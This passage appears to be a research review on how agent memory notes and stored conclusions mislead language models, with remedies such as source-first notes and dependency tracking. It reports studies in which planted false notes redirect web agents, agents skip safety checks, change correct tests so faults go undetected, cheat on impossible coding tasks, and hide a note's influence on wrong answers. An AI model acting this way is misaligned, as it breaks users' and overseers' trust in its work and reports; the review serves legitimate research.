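A control shows that a long history isn't harmful in itself. On a subset of the cases in which the user changes task, the score was 92.3% with no memory, 94.4% with a history after the researchers removed the trap, and 31.1% with the trap left in. With only a quarter of the trap history, the score still fell to 36.0%.

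The size of that drop depends a lot on the grading. Correctness fell from 96.9% to 45.3%, but the format score fell further, from 86.3% to 21.9%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies instead, correctness with the trap was 69.5%. The two judges may disagree about whether to count a reply as correct when it gives the right voltage inside unwanted XML. The subset was also harder than the whole group, on which Gemini scored 47.0% with the full conversation.

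Wang and colleagues also tested whether a user's abuse in the remembered history makes answers worse. In their example, both histories state that the standard drug for a severe allergic reaction is unsafe for one child with a rare condition, but only one history includes the user's insults. The final question is about a different, previously healthy child. Across the group, correctness was 92.3% with no memory, 91.1% with the abuse-free history and 66.4% with the abusive one. The medical facts were the same in both histories, so the abuse caused most of the loss.

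Agents that act in an environment make similar mistakes. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent given a task in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The agent's memory supplied a procedure for a goal that looked similar but was the opposite. The agent followed it word for word and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. An agent without memory solved the same task.

An agent may also have no way to know the limits of a lesson when it writes the lesson down. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows agents through games whose rules they have to discover. One game reverses a control between levels 4 and 5, and all three runs of Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into level 5. That direction was right throughout level 4, so no record of that level could have shown that it would change.

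Agents can do worse as they accumulate outdated experience. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents one, three or ten earlier tasks that used an old version of a tool, and their success rates on the new version were 46%, 33% and 26%. Agents whose experience was still valid succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. Outdated experience was therefore much worse than current experience, but the study doesn't show that it is worse than none, because the final tasks were impossible without some earlier experience.

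### How a false note affects a series of actions

A month before Wang and colleagues' paper, *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) introduced an unrelated benchmark also called MemTrapBench. Its agents work in a web browser, and the harmful notes are false. In one task, the agent has to review a product in an online shop. The false note contains instructions to go to the account page and avoid the product page, where the review form is.

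An agent takes many actions in one task, so a final score can't show where a note did its damage. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the process into three stages:

- *entry*: the note changes the first action that it can affect
- *propagation*: the change carries over into later actions
- *recovery*: the agent gets back to a correct path.

The experiments test these stages by varying when the agent can see the note. An early note appears only at the first step, to test entry. A persistent note appears at every step, so comparing it with an early note shows how much repeated exposure adds. A late note appears only from the third step, after the agent has begun to follow its own plan. Each run is paired with one that starts from the same state but has no note.

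The first tests used 77 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. On Qwen3.5-27B, a persistent false note lowered success by 20.8 points, about 2.4 times as much as an early one. A late note had less effect, but a typical run lasted only about seven steps, so the note had little time to matter.

Chen and colleagues also had a model judge whether the agent's first action followed the false note. The table shows how often the action followed the note, and the success rate on those tasks without and with the note.

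| Model | Followed the note | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% |

All five models followed the note at similar rates, 63% to 72%, but the models that did better without it lost more. Chen and colleagues call this the "compliance trap". The losses clearly differ from zero only for the last two models. Chen and colleagues also kept only tasks on which an early note had changed the outcome for one of the Qwen models, which favours large losses for those models.

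Their own benchmark avoids this problem because they didn't select its 231 tasks by how much a note changed the outcome. The typical task takes 15 steps and has a tempting wrong route as well as the right one. The table shows success rates (%) with a persistent note of each kind. The irrelevant note is good advice for a different task on the same type of site.

| Model | No note | Helpful note | False note | Irrelevant note |
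|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 42.0 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5 | 53.2 | 1.3 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9 | 62.3 | 6.9 | 31.2 |

The irrelevant note changed success by less than three points in either direction, so extra text can't explain the harm from the false one.

The better models again lost more, mostly because they started with higher success rates. With the false note, the three open models each completed only 3 of the 231 tasks, so each lost nearly all of its starting success rate. Gemini lost the smallest share of its starting rate (79%, against 88% to 94% for the others). These results don't show that stronger models are more easily misled, but they do show that a false note can remove most of the advantage of using a stronger model.

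The evidence on recovery is harder to interpret. On the WebArena tasks, Qwen agents that strayed from the actions of their note-free run returned to them in about 13% of cases after a false note and in 28% to 40% after a helpful one. The Gemma agents showed no such gap. On Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, the open models returned in 45% to 61% of runs with a false note but almost never succeeded. Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to early mistakes that an agent can't undo, such as submitting a wrong form. But the note-free runs also failed 77% to 89% of the time, so returning to their actions often meant following a run that had itself failed.

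### Lessons that agents draw too broadly

For both benchmarks called MemTrapBench, the researchers wrote the misleading material themselves or had a model write it. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) instead let agents write their own notes during harmless tasks. They then tested six recent models, five Claude models and GPT-5.6, in new sessions with and without such notes.

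In the first experiment, the user asks for a routine coding chore and tells the agent it doesn't need to keep asking for confirmation. The agent finishes the chore and writes a note. A new session then simulates a task where a mistake would be serious and a simple check would reveal a problem. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check in fewer than 1% of episodes. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

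An agent can overgeneralise when it writes a note or when it acts on one. Suppose the user gave permission only for deleting old files. An agent that follows the note's wording exactly will still ask about everything else if the note includes that condition, but will act without asking in every situation if the note omits it. Assuming that asking was necessary everywhere else, omitting the condition raises the agent's rate of harmful actions from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that the new situation x differs from c₀, the one in which the user gave permission.

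Liang and colleagues had 599 notes rated for breadth, and 93% were rated broader than the user's instruction. To separate the two routes, they also gave agents the original transcript in place of a note. A transcript keeps the original conditions, so any harm it causes must arise when the agent acts. Transcripts raised the rate of skipped checks to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and notes usually raised it further, so both routes seem to matter. But a note's breadth rating did not consistently predict how much harm it did. Notes may also do more harm than transcripts simply because an instruction stands out more in a short note.

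In the second experiment, on feedback, agents were more lenient about a user's work when they had notes showing that the user had earlier asked for kindness during a painful time. Sonnet 4.6 missed errors in 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions with these notes and 22.0% without them. Notes from users who had been hurt by uncritical feedback had a larger, opposite effect. Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%, although the test included only 40 such arguments.

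In the third, agents correctly repaired outdated software tests. When they later met correct tests that had caught a real fault, they often changed those tests so that the fault went undetected. Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 82% of episodes with its notes, 1% with transcripts and 3% with neither. This is the clearest evidence that writing the note can itself create the problem.

The same kind of note raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by violating the specification. Liang and colleagues report that the increase was larger for stronger Sonnet and Opus models. However, the rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model they tested, rose only from 18% to 19%, so the effect doesn't always grow with capability.

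All the new tasks in these experiments were outside the notes' proper scope, and the software loaded the notes whether or not they were relevant, so the rates don't estimate how often harm would occur in ordinary use. If 1 task in 50 were serious enough to need a check, a rate of 81% would mean about 16 skipped checks in 1,000 tasks. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage each skipped check does and how much the user gains from fewer interruptions, which the experiments didn't measure.

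### Notes about what a user believes

A note can accurately record a user's false belief, such as that antibiotics cure flu, but a model that treats the belief as medical knowledge will give bad advice. *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy*, an article that the AI company Writer published in June 2026, presents two papers by the company's researchers on this problem.

In the first study, *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues simulated conversations in which a user defends a misconception. They passed each conversation to one of three commercial memory systems, then gave a model the resulting notes and a related question. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the answer the misconception implied.

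For GPT-5.2, this happened on 1.1% of science and medical questions when the model had the full conversation and on 2.6% to 3.7% when it had the notes. On moral dilemmas, the rate was 5.7% with the conversation and 18.1% to 41.2% with the notes.

The effect on moral dilemmas is much larger but harder to interpret. The dilemmas come from a collection for which people largely agreed on the right action, but a model might still take a remembered moral view as the standard the user wants it to apply. The science results are a better guide to how often such notes make models state falsehoods, and there the increase was only about two percentage points.

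Much of the difference seems to come from what the systems left out. With Mem0, one of the three, the assistant's objections in the earlier conversation barely changed the rate on moral dilemmas, which was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user and 42.1% when it had objected. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction.

The same notes can also pass on correct beliefs. When the user had been right, the model corrected 38% to 43% of its wrong answers to science questions with notes and 40% with the full conversation, so the notes added errors there without a clear benefit over the conversation. On moral dilemmas, the model corrected 87% of its wrong answers with two of the systems, compared with 72% with the full conversation. This comparison probably rests on only about ten questions, because GPT-5.2 initially got about 95% of the 200 dilemmas right.

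Separate memory software wrote these notes, but agents that keep their own notes can have the same problem. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) offers 1,600 tasks that test whether an agent accepts a user's claim, writes it down and relies on it in a later chat, where the agent can't see the original conversation.

For *The Price of Agreement*, the second Writer paper, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) wrote notes about a user's preferences and past behaviour that deliberately contradicted the right answers to financial questions. With such a note in the prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions about company filings fell from 87% to 49%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 83% to 24%. When the note arrived as the result of a memory search, GPT-5.2 scored 79% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 39%. Both models scored 83% when given neutral information, so it was the contradiction that lowered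 their accuracy.

The results varied between tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 89% to 55% on the same questions, but on a second test, where it had to find the documents itself, it scored 65% without the note and 66% with the note in the prompt. Models also often failed to mention that a note had influenced them. According to the Writer article, when the note came from a memory search on this second test, most models omitted this influence from more than 90% of their wrong answers, but the paper's figures show this for four of the eight models.

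### Notes on ordinary tasks

The notes in these studies were mostly false, out of place or deliberately at odds with the right answer. Before choosing their 77 sensitive tasks, Chen and colleagues tested two models on all 684 WebArena tasks that don't involve maps. Software generated the notes and retrieved those that looked relevant. With these notes, average success fell by 1.9 points for Qwen3.5-9B and rose by 1.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B.

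Three other kinds of note, including one that had passed a quality filter, produced changes of between −2.3 and +1.7 points. Only two of the eight results, the −1.9 and the +1.7, are statistically significant at the usual threshold, and neither would be after correcting for eight comparisons. The notes may do a little harm or a little good, but the losses of 20 points or more on the built and selected tasks are far from typical.

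An average effect near zero could mean that helpful and harmful notes cancel out, or that agents hardly use their notes. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) examined this in 8,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs. Four configurations of three memory systems came within 0.4 points of the success rate without memory. Most retrieved notes were irrelevant, and agents ignored 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. The notes they did act on helped far more often than they misdirected them.

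Other systems produce clear gains. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), lessons from 16 tasks raised success on 86 new tasks by 9 to 17 points. The lessons helped only where the new tasks still contained the kinds of failure they addressed. *Hippo* (2026), a system that controls when an agent reuses past experience, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's WebArena score by 8.7%, so even a strong recent model can benefit from notes.

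How well notes work also depends on the type of task. In *Memory Tax* (2026), turning past runs into general strategies could work better on web tasks than showing the agent the most similar past runs. On tasks that required software tools, several methods that produced such strategies did worse than showing the similar runs.

The break-even calculation for stored conclusions carries over to these notes. If a helpful note raises success by g points and a false one lowers it by l, the share of false notes has to stay below

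g ÷ (g + l)

On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, helpful notes raised Qwen3.5-27B's success by 30.7 points and false notes lowered it by 21.2, so notes would help on balance as long as fewer than 59% were false. That limit is probably too high, because on about a quarter of these tasks the helpful note supplied a value that the agent needed and had trouble finding. On the 77 WebArena tasks, helpful notes raised the same model's success by only 1.3 points and false ones lowered it by 20.8, which puts the limit at about 6%.

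## What must a memory keep so that its errors can be corrected?

A memory must keep either the facts behind a conclusion or a way to retrieve them. A correction such as "the pens subtotal is wrong" identifies the step to redo but doesn't give the right answer, so it helps only if the inputs to that step are available.

A model can recalculate the cost of the pens and get the correct total of $46 if its note lists the items on the shopping bill, but it has no step to redo if the note has only the $55 total. Keeping the wrong $27 subtotal for the pens doesn't help, because the model could work out that the notebooks cost 55 − 27 = $28 but still couldn't price the pens. Adding the line "9 pens at $2" to the total and subtotal would be enough, since 55 − 27 + 18 = 46.

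That much is arithmetic. Whether models use the items when they have them, and whether ordinary memory software keeps them, are questions for experiments.

### Notes of equal length

Kwon compared three kinds of note at four retention levels, which set how much of the bill a note keeps. At the two higher levels, every note lists both the items and the wrong figures. At the two lower levels, the conclusion-only note keeps the wrong total without the items, while the source-first note keeps the items without the wrong figures. The padded note is a conclusion-only note with enough neutral filler to make it at least as long as the source-first note. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B recovered the true total after a directed correction.

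| Retention level | Conclusion-only | Padded conclusion-only | Source-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 61% | 85% | 61% |
| 0.6 | 82% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 99% |

The conclusion-only note fails even when it is padded to at least the length of the source-first note, so its failure isn't due to having less text. Length was an unlikely explanation anyway, because filler can't supply a missing fact such as the price of a pen.

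In the source-first column, Llama recovered in 61% of trials when the note kept everything and in 99% when it kept the items without the wrong figures. With the items and only the wrong total, the rate was 95%, so the wrong subtotal probably caused most of the failures. Dropping the old conclusion therefore saves space and removes an anchor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered every time even with the old total beside the items, so for strong models there is little reason to drop it if the note has room for both.

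Having the items also helped the two Claude models resist a bad correction. When a user insisted on a wrong total, both still gave the true total in every trial. Llama's note also listed the right items, but it accepted the wrong total in every trial where the user repeated it over four turns. When the note held only the conclusion, Opus stated the correct total in only 22% of trials, even though the user had supplied it. In the rest it declined to answer, which is understandable because it had no way to check the total.

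### Existing memory systems

Kwon also tested three kinds of memory software, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the memories. LangChain's summary memory keeps a running summary, Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves those that look relevant, and a plain vector search retrieves whole turns of the conversation. For comparison, Kwon used a single prompt to have the model write source-first memories. The prompt told it to keep every fact, quantity and unit needed to recompute the answer, and not to state the answer as established.

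Notes from the automatic writer led to recovery in 49% to 88% of trials, depending on the task and the model reading them. The recovery rate was 18 to 32 percentage points higher than with the LangChain summary on arithmetic, but the two were about the same on logic puzzles. Mem0 led to recovery in 9% to 12% of arithmetic trials, and the search in about 7% with the two Claude models.

The summary dropped the items. Mem0 kept them but added an average of 38 numbers that weren't in the conversation. Some were invented and some were correctly calculated, and the readers couldn't tell them apart. The search mostly found turns that repeated the wrong total. Searching for the original items instead raised recovery only from 6% to 9%, because the items appeared once in the conversation and the total came up repeatedly after that.

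Using a stronger model to write the memory removes much of this problem. When Sonnet wrote the LangChain summary and Llama read it, recovery on arithmetic rose from 38% to 88%. When Sonnet did both, recovery was 91% with the ordinary summary and 100% with the source-first prompt. The evidence for Mem0 is mixed. With a stronger writer, recovery fell by three trials out of 24 on arithmetic but rose from 25% to 46% on logic. Kwon nevertheless concludes that a stronger writer makes Mem0 worse.

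The important details are easy to spot in a short bill. In the longer sessions where one dull rule determines an amount of money, the writer has to notice that rule among names, places and chatter. As Kwon shortened the notes, recovery from Llama's ordinary summaries fell from 46% to zero, while recovery with a source-first prompt stayed between 56% and 82%.

Some independent evidence supports keeping the original text. In *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), storing verbatim pieces of long conversations led to more correct answers than storing Mem0's extracted facts, both overall and on questions about time (47.9% against 36.6%), even though Mem0 could retrieve twice as many entries. Mem0's rewriting had lost or changed dates. The better results with verbatim text seem to conflict with the poor results of plain search in Kwon's test. Plain search probably did poorly there because Kwon's conversations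 repeat a wrong total many times, so a search for relevant text finds the error.

### Does a stronger reader help?

Kwon argues that a stronger reader model helps most when only part of the source survives, because no model can recover the answer without a source, and even a weak one can recover it from a complete and simple source. This is plausible, but the experiments support it less well than Kwon suggests.

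The main evidence comes from a series of increasingly long bills with a fixed limit on the length of the note. The largest gap between Opus and Llama, 46 points, appears for 14-item bills with all 14 items in the note, where Opus recovered in 100% of trials and Llama in 54%. Kwon describes the 46-point gap as the result for a partial source, but when even one item was missing, both models scored zero. The gap shows that Llama has trouble adding up 14 purchases and does not measure the ability to fill in missing ones.

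The logic puzzles are a fairer test, because their conclusion-only notes keep a clue. With these notes, Grok recovered in 42% to 50% of trials, compared with 12% by guessing, while Llama did no better than its own guessing rate. Grok's lead over Llama was 26 to 45 points with the partial clues and 16 to 17 with the full set. Model strength alone doesn't explain the result, because Sonnet and Opus never recovered from the most compressed of these notes, on which Grok scored 50%, though they may have tended to decline instead of answering.

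### Wrong actions on customer records

Kwon applied the same comparison to actions, using 12 retail cases from tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In each case, the agent had to exchange or modify one item. The source-first note kept the options the customer had asked for, and the conclusion-only note kept the exchange already chosen. An attempt succeeded if the shop's database ended up in the correct state.

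Averaged over eight models, recovery was 76% with source-first notes, 6% with conclusion-only notes, 4% with padded notes and 3% with an empty memory. Kwon writes that recovery with source-first notes rises with the reader's capability, but Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 26% and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 63%. Gemini often failed to follow the required format, which probably explains its low score.

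The models in that test could decline to act. Kwon then gave them a note that contained only a conclusion and required them to act, first with the option of transferring the customer to a human and then without it. The table shows six of the eight models. Some replies fitted neither category.

| Model | Wrong exchange, transfer possible | Transferred | Wrong exchange, no transfer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
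| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 3% | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 85% | 47% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7% | 93% | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 100% | 4% | 75% |

Four models nearly always used the transfer when they had it. Without it, only Opus usually refused to act. A developer who wants an agent to stop when its memory is inadequate should therefore give it an explicit way to do so. With source-first notes, the more capable models still recovered in 97% to 100% of trials when they had to act. These runs don't show how much the stored conclusion contributed to the wrong exchanges, because a model that must act without notes may also choose wrongly, and Kwon reports no matching runs with an empty memory.

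### When the source doesn't fit

A source-first note works only if it can hold everything the answer depends on. Kwon's notes could hold every item from bills of up to 5 items with a 300-character limit, and up to 14 with a 600-character limit. Llama recovered in 88% of trials when every item fitted and in none when any were missing.

Part of this fragility comes from dropping the old figures. If the note still contained the old total and the wrong subtotal, a model could replace just that subtotal (55 − 27 + 18) without the other items, but only if the note had also kept the disputed item.

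Irrelevant entries can also push out relevant ones. Kwon mixed four purchases with decoys, which were items the customer had considered but not bought. When the note listed entries in order until it was full, recovery was almost perfect with no decoys and zero with eight, whichever model read it. A note with only the four purchases kept working. With the automatic writer, which had to pick out the purchases itself, recovery was 62% to 88% with up to 16 decoys, but there were only eight trials at each point.

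I worry most about incomplete notes, because Opus added up the items it could see and gave the result as the full total, without any warning, in all 96 trials. That sum can be further from the truth than the old conclusion. If a note included the notebooks but left out the pens, the model would answer $28, which is $18 too low, while the original $55 was $9 too high.

One remedy is a completeness tag, a line stating how many of the original items the note preserves. With a tag showing that an item was missing, Opus pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 trials. Llama did so in only 6, and in 62 it gave a partial sum without saying that it was incomplete. Kwon says the tag can't work when there are decoys. It would show that entries were missing, but not whether they were purchases.

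*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) makes the related argument that a coding agent has little reason to look for removed material if it doesn't know what was removed. A tag is more useful when the agent can look up the original material.

The other remedy is to check the note when the software writes it, while the full source is still available. The software calculates the answer once from the note and once from the full source, and flags the note if the answers differ. For the shopping bill, the full list gives $46 and a note without the pens gives $28, so the software would flag the note. In Kwon's data this check caught all 456 incomplete notes, and recovery from the notes that passed was 93%. The check doesn't depend on the model that later reads the note, but it requires knowing which calculation a future question will need, which is obvious for a bill but often not for a conversation.

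*Slipstream* (2026) avoids that requirement by checking a summary against what the agent does next with its original context. In one of its examples, a summary left out the correct candidate from a list of three, and the agent never recovered it. Most such errors appeared within the first few steps after the summary, so a short overlap could catch many of them.

### Notes made from earlier notes

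An agent that works for a long time may summarise its own summaries. Kwon simulated this with a running total. At each step, the model received one purchase, gave the new total and wrote a note of at most 200 characters. That note was the only information from the past available at the next step. The first purchase came with a subtotal that was $7 too high.

If the notebooks cost $28 but the model records $35, adding $18 for the pens gives $53 instead of $46. Every later total is also $7 too high, even though each addition is correct. Over eight steps with conclusion-only notes, Llama averaged 7.3 wrong totals and Sonnet averaged 7.0, counting the step with the planted error. Without a planted error, neither model had any wrong totals.

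Most of the spread of error that Kwon describes is one mistake carried forward. In single-step chains, the planted error led to a wrong total 70% to 80% of the time. At that rate, carrying the error through eight steps would give about six wrong totals. When the user pointed out the mistake at the end, the models recovered the true total in at most 8% of chains with four or more steps.

Source-first notes led to recovery in 88% to 100% of chains with one or two steps, 69% to 75% of chains with four steps, and no chains with eight. At eight steps, the purchases no longer all fit in 200 characters, so both models failed at the same length. For someone who needs only a rough figure, a conclusion-only note might even be better at that length, because its total is off by $7 while the source-first note is missing whole purchases.

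Nobody seems to have repeated Kwon's correction test independently, but other researchers have measured how much is lost when a text is summarized repeatedly. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), 91% of a project's constraints survived one round of summarizing, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. The later summaries were also more compressed relative to the original (31 times after three rounds, against 9 after one), so repetition may not be the only cause of the loss.

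*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) compared overwriting summaries with keeping the original text. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read a document containing 12 facts. It recalled 33% to 56% of them when each summary replaced the last, and about 95% when it could search the original text.

The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They gave GPT-5.4 a stream of abstract puzzles with correct solutions, had it write down lessons, and tested it on new puzzles of the same kinds. Between runs, they changed only the rules for updating the written lessons.

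| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, and sees the old ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original solutions instead | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. But forbidding it gained only 7 points when the model could still see its old notes, and hiding those notes gained another 20. The old notes seem to have biased the new ones, which would be a form of anchoring that occurs while the model writes its memory.

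Newer models showed a similar decline when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without memory. With memory, it reached 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, so its memory was still better than none. These tests measure how useful lessons are for new puzzles and don't involve a user's correction, so they support keeping the source but don't replicate Kwon's result.

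### Recording what a conclusion depends on

A memory can also keep its conclusions if it records where they came from. If the software retains the full conversation, a note can hold the total and a pointer to the bill. Kwon accepts that the problem doesn't arise then. These records also let the software find conclusions that a later correction has made doubtful. According to *PACMI* (2026), this idea goes back to truth maintenance systems, programs described in 1979 that stored the reasons for each belief and withdrew the belief when a reason failed.

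*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Tether and applies it to agents that publish software. For example, a library might pass a security check partly because its signing key is valid, and weeks later a user mentions that the key has been revoked. The stored verdict was true when the agent saved it, but it doesn't mention the key. Tether saves a list of what each verdict depends on and marks the verdict as unsettled when anything on the list no longer holds.

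In simulated histories, agents with an ordinary memory of facts published 62% of the items that had become unsafe through such a dependency. With Tether they published 0.3%, and they needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. In this case the memory has to contain the dependencies but not the source, because the agent can run the check again. When users mentioned the dependencies in different sessions from the verdicts, the unsafe rate rose to between 9% and 22%.

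A system may not need to record every dependency. Suppose an order can ship if either of two warehouses has stock, and both do. The system only needs to record that the conclusion depends on the first warehouse. If the second runs out, the order can still ship, and if the first runs out, the system reconsiders the order using both. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a model choose which dependencies to record for yes-or-no conclusions like this one. In the longest chains of reasoning, following the recorded links from a corrected fact reached only half of the conclusions that had depended on it, but at least 95% of those that were now wrong. The same number of links chosen at random reached about two-thirds of the wrong ones. For a total such as a shopping bill, the system has to record every dependency, because every item changes the result.

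Chae and colleagues also show that correcting a fact isn't enough if the old conclusion drawn from it stays in memory. Accuracy was 90.7% when memory held both the corrected fact and the outdated conclusion, and 99.6% after they removed the conclusion. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the harm came from the conclusion's content rather than its length.

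*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a system that keeps replaced values instead of deleting them. If a budget changes from $30,000 to $50,000 and the user later says the change was a mistake, the system restores the $30,000. In tests with Qwen3-4B, the system recovered the earlier value every time it had recorded the mistaken change, and never when the old value had been deleted. Keeping old values helps only if the right value was once in memory, so it would not repair the $55 note, because the model never stored $46.

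## Which remedies reduce anchoring, and what do they cost?

The most reliable remedy is to leave the wrong text out and let the model start again, but this also discards anything useful in it. Cleaning a wrong draft before the model uses it often recovers most of the lost accuracy, but takes at least twice the computation. Prompts and training have helped less consistently, and one kind of training made a model much worse at using correct drafts.

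### Instructions

The earliest attempts used only prompts. Lou and Sun told GPT models to reason step by step, reflect on their answers or ignore the anchor, but none of these was enough. They recommended instead giving the model hints from several angles, so that low and high anchors pull in opposite directions. The pulls cancel only if the anchors are about equally far from the answer, so choosing balanced anchors requires already having a fair idea of the answer. For example, if a model's own estimate is 300, anchors of 200 and 400 roughly balance, but anchors of 200 and 900 probably don't.

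Later results are mixed. A warning nearly removed the influence of an earlier wrong label on GPT-4.1's classifications, but telling gpt-oss-120B that it was in an anchoring study had no effect. Jhang found that asking models from late 2026 for several estimates instead of one did not reduce the bias uniformly.

Cheng and colleagues give the fullest comparison of remedies for wrong drafts, because they tried several on the same problems. The table shows accuracy (%) on 21 problems from the 2025 HMMT contest. The last two columns show results when the model first revised or filtered the draft, which the section on cleaning explains.

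| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, no instruction to check | Labelled wrong | Revised first | Filtered first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 42.3 | 27.1 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 53.0 | 40.0 | 68.8 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3 | 34.2 | 36.6 | 33.9 | 38.7 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 40.8 | 42.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1 | 54.2 | 51.2 | 59.2 | 63.1 | 62.2 |
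| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 77.1 | 74.4 | 92.0 |

No single wording works best for every model. Labelling the draft as wrong brought both Nemotron models within four points of their scores without a draft. As on AIME, this label made GPT-OSS-120B worse, and GPT-OSS-20B gained most from deleting the instruction to check.

A label also requires somebody to know that the draft is wrong, and anyone who knows that can usually delete the draft instead. Labelling makes sense mainly when the draft contains steps worth keeping or when the software can't edit the history.

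Asking a model to check its own record also uses up context. When Sinha and colleagues had models recheck their running totals, Gemma 3 models that wrote out their working became more accurate in the early turns. But their longer replies filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply than without the checks.

### Leaving text out

Sinha and colleagues also tried a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. On the running-total task, Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer as the window shrank. This gain doesn't come only from removing the model's earlier mistakes, because a smaller window also shortens the context, and longer contexts lowered accuracy on this task too.

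The short window works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. It fails when a later step depends on an older turn. A short window can also prevent new errors, but if the model writes 67 instead of 57 and the window then drops the earlier turns, the model can't detect or correct the mistake from the remaining context. The error is then permanent unless the software keeps the source somewhere else.

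Taking several answers and choosing the most common one doesn't remove the errors if every answer comes from the same history. When Sinha and colleagues did this on each turn with Gemma 3 12B, accuracy rose only slightly, and much less than when the model used the same number of tokens for written reasoning. Voting worked better on Cheng and colleagues' contest problems, probably because those attempts were independent and none had a wrong draft in its context.

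Starting afresh matches the clean-slate baseline by definition, but it loses whatever the omitted text would have contributed. That loss is large when the omitted text is a correct draft. GPT-OSS-20B scored 18 to 30 points higher with a correct draft than with no draft, depending on the contest.

### Cleaning a draft before using it

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways to keep the useful parts of a draft. In *revision*, the model corrects the draft, then solves the problem with the corrected version in its context. In *filtering*, the model first writes a general strategy for the problem without seeing the draft. It then picks out the steps of the draft that are correct and fit the strategy, and solves the problem with only those steps in its context.

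Filtering was more dependable than revision. Across six models and eight tests, it came within five points of the no-draft score, or beat it, in 40 of the 48 combinations, compared with 23 for revision. Revision did well on some of the contests but badly on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B scored 57.6% with no draft, 34.2% with a wrong draft and 27.0% after revising that draft. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the draft's influence on the revision itself. Filtering avoids part of that influence because the model writes its strategy before it sees the draft.

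For the GPT-OSS models, these gains are somewhat smaller than they look. Both methods omit the instruction to check the draft from their final prompt, so the fair baseline is a prompt with the raw draft and without that instruction. Against that baseline, revision improves GPT-OSS-20B's score on the 2025 HMMT problems by 20 points (from 42.3% to 62.2%) instead of 42.

Some scores are higher than the clean-slate baseline, such as Nemotron-32B's 92.0% against 80.4%. The filtered draft may have contained useful steps, but the model also had more passes at the problem. Revision takes two passes and filtering takes three, so compute at least doubles, and it grows with the number of drafts. Two or three independent attempts with a vote would use about as much compute, so comparing them with cleaning the draft would show whether keeping it improves accuracy.

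Filtering results can also be erratic. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B scored 58.4% after filtering one wrong draft and 31.7% after filtering two. On MMLU-Redux, it scored 39.1% after filtering one and 66.9% after filtering two. It's hard to see why a second wrong draft would help that much, so something other than the quality of the filtering probably affected these scores.

These tests used only wrong drafts, so they don't measure how often a model wrongly changes or discards a sound step, which would lower its accuracy on correct drafts.

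### Training a model to start afresh

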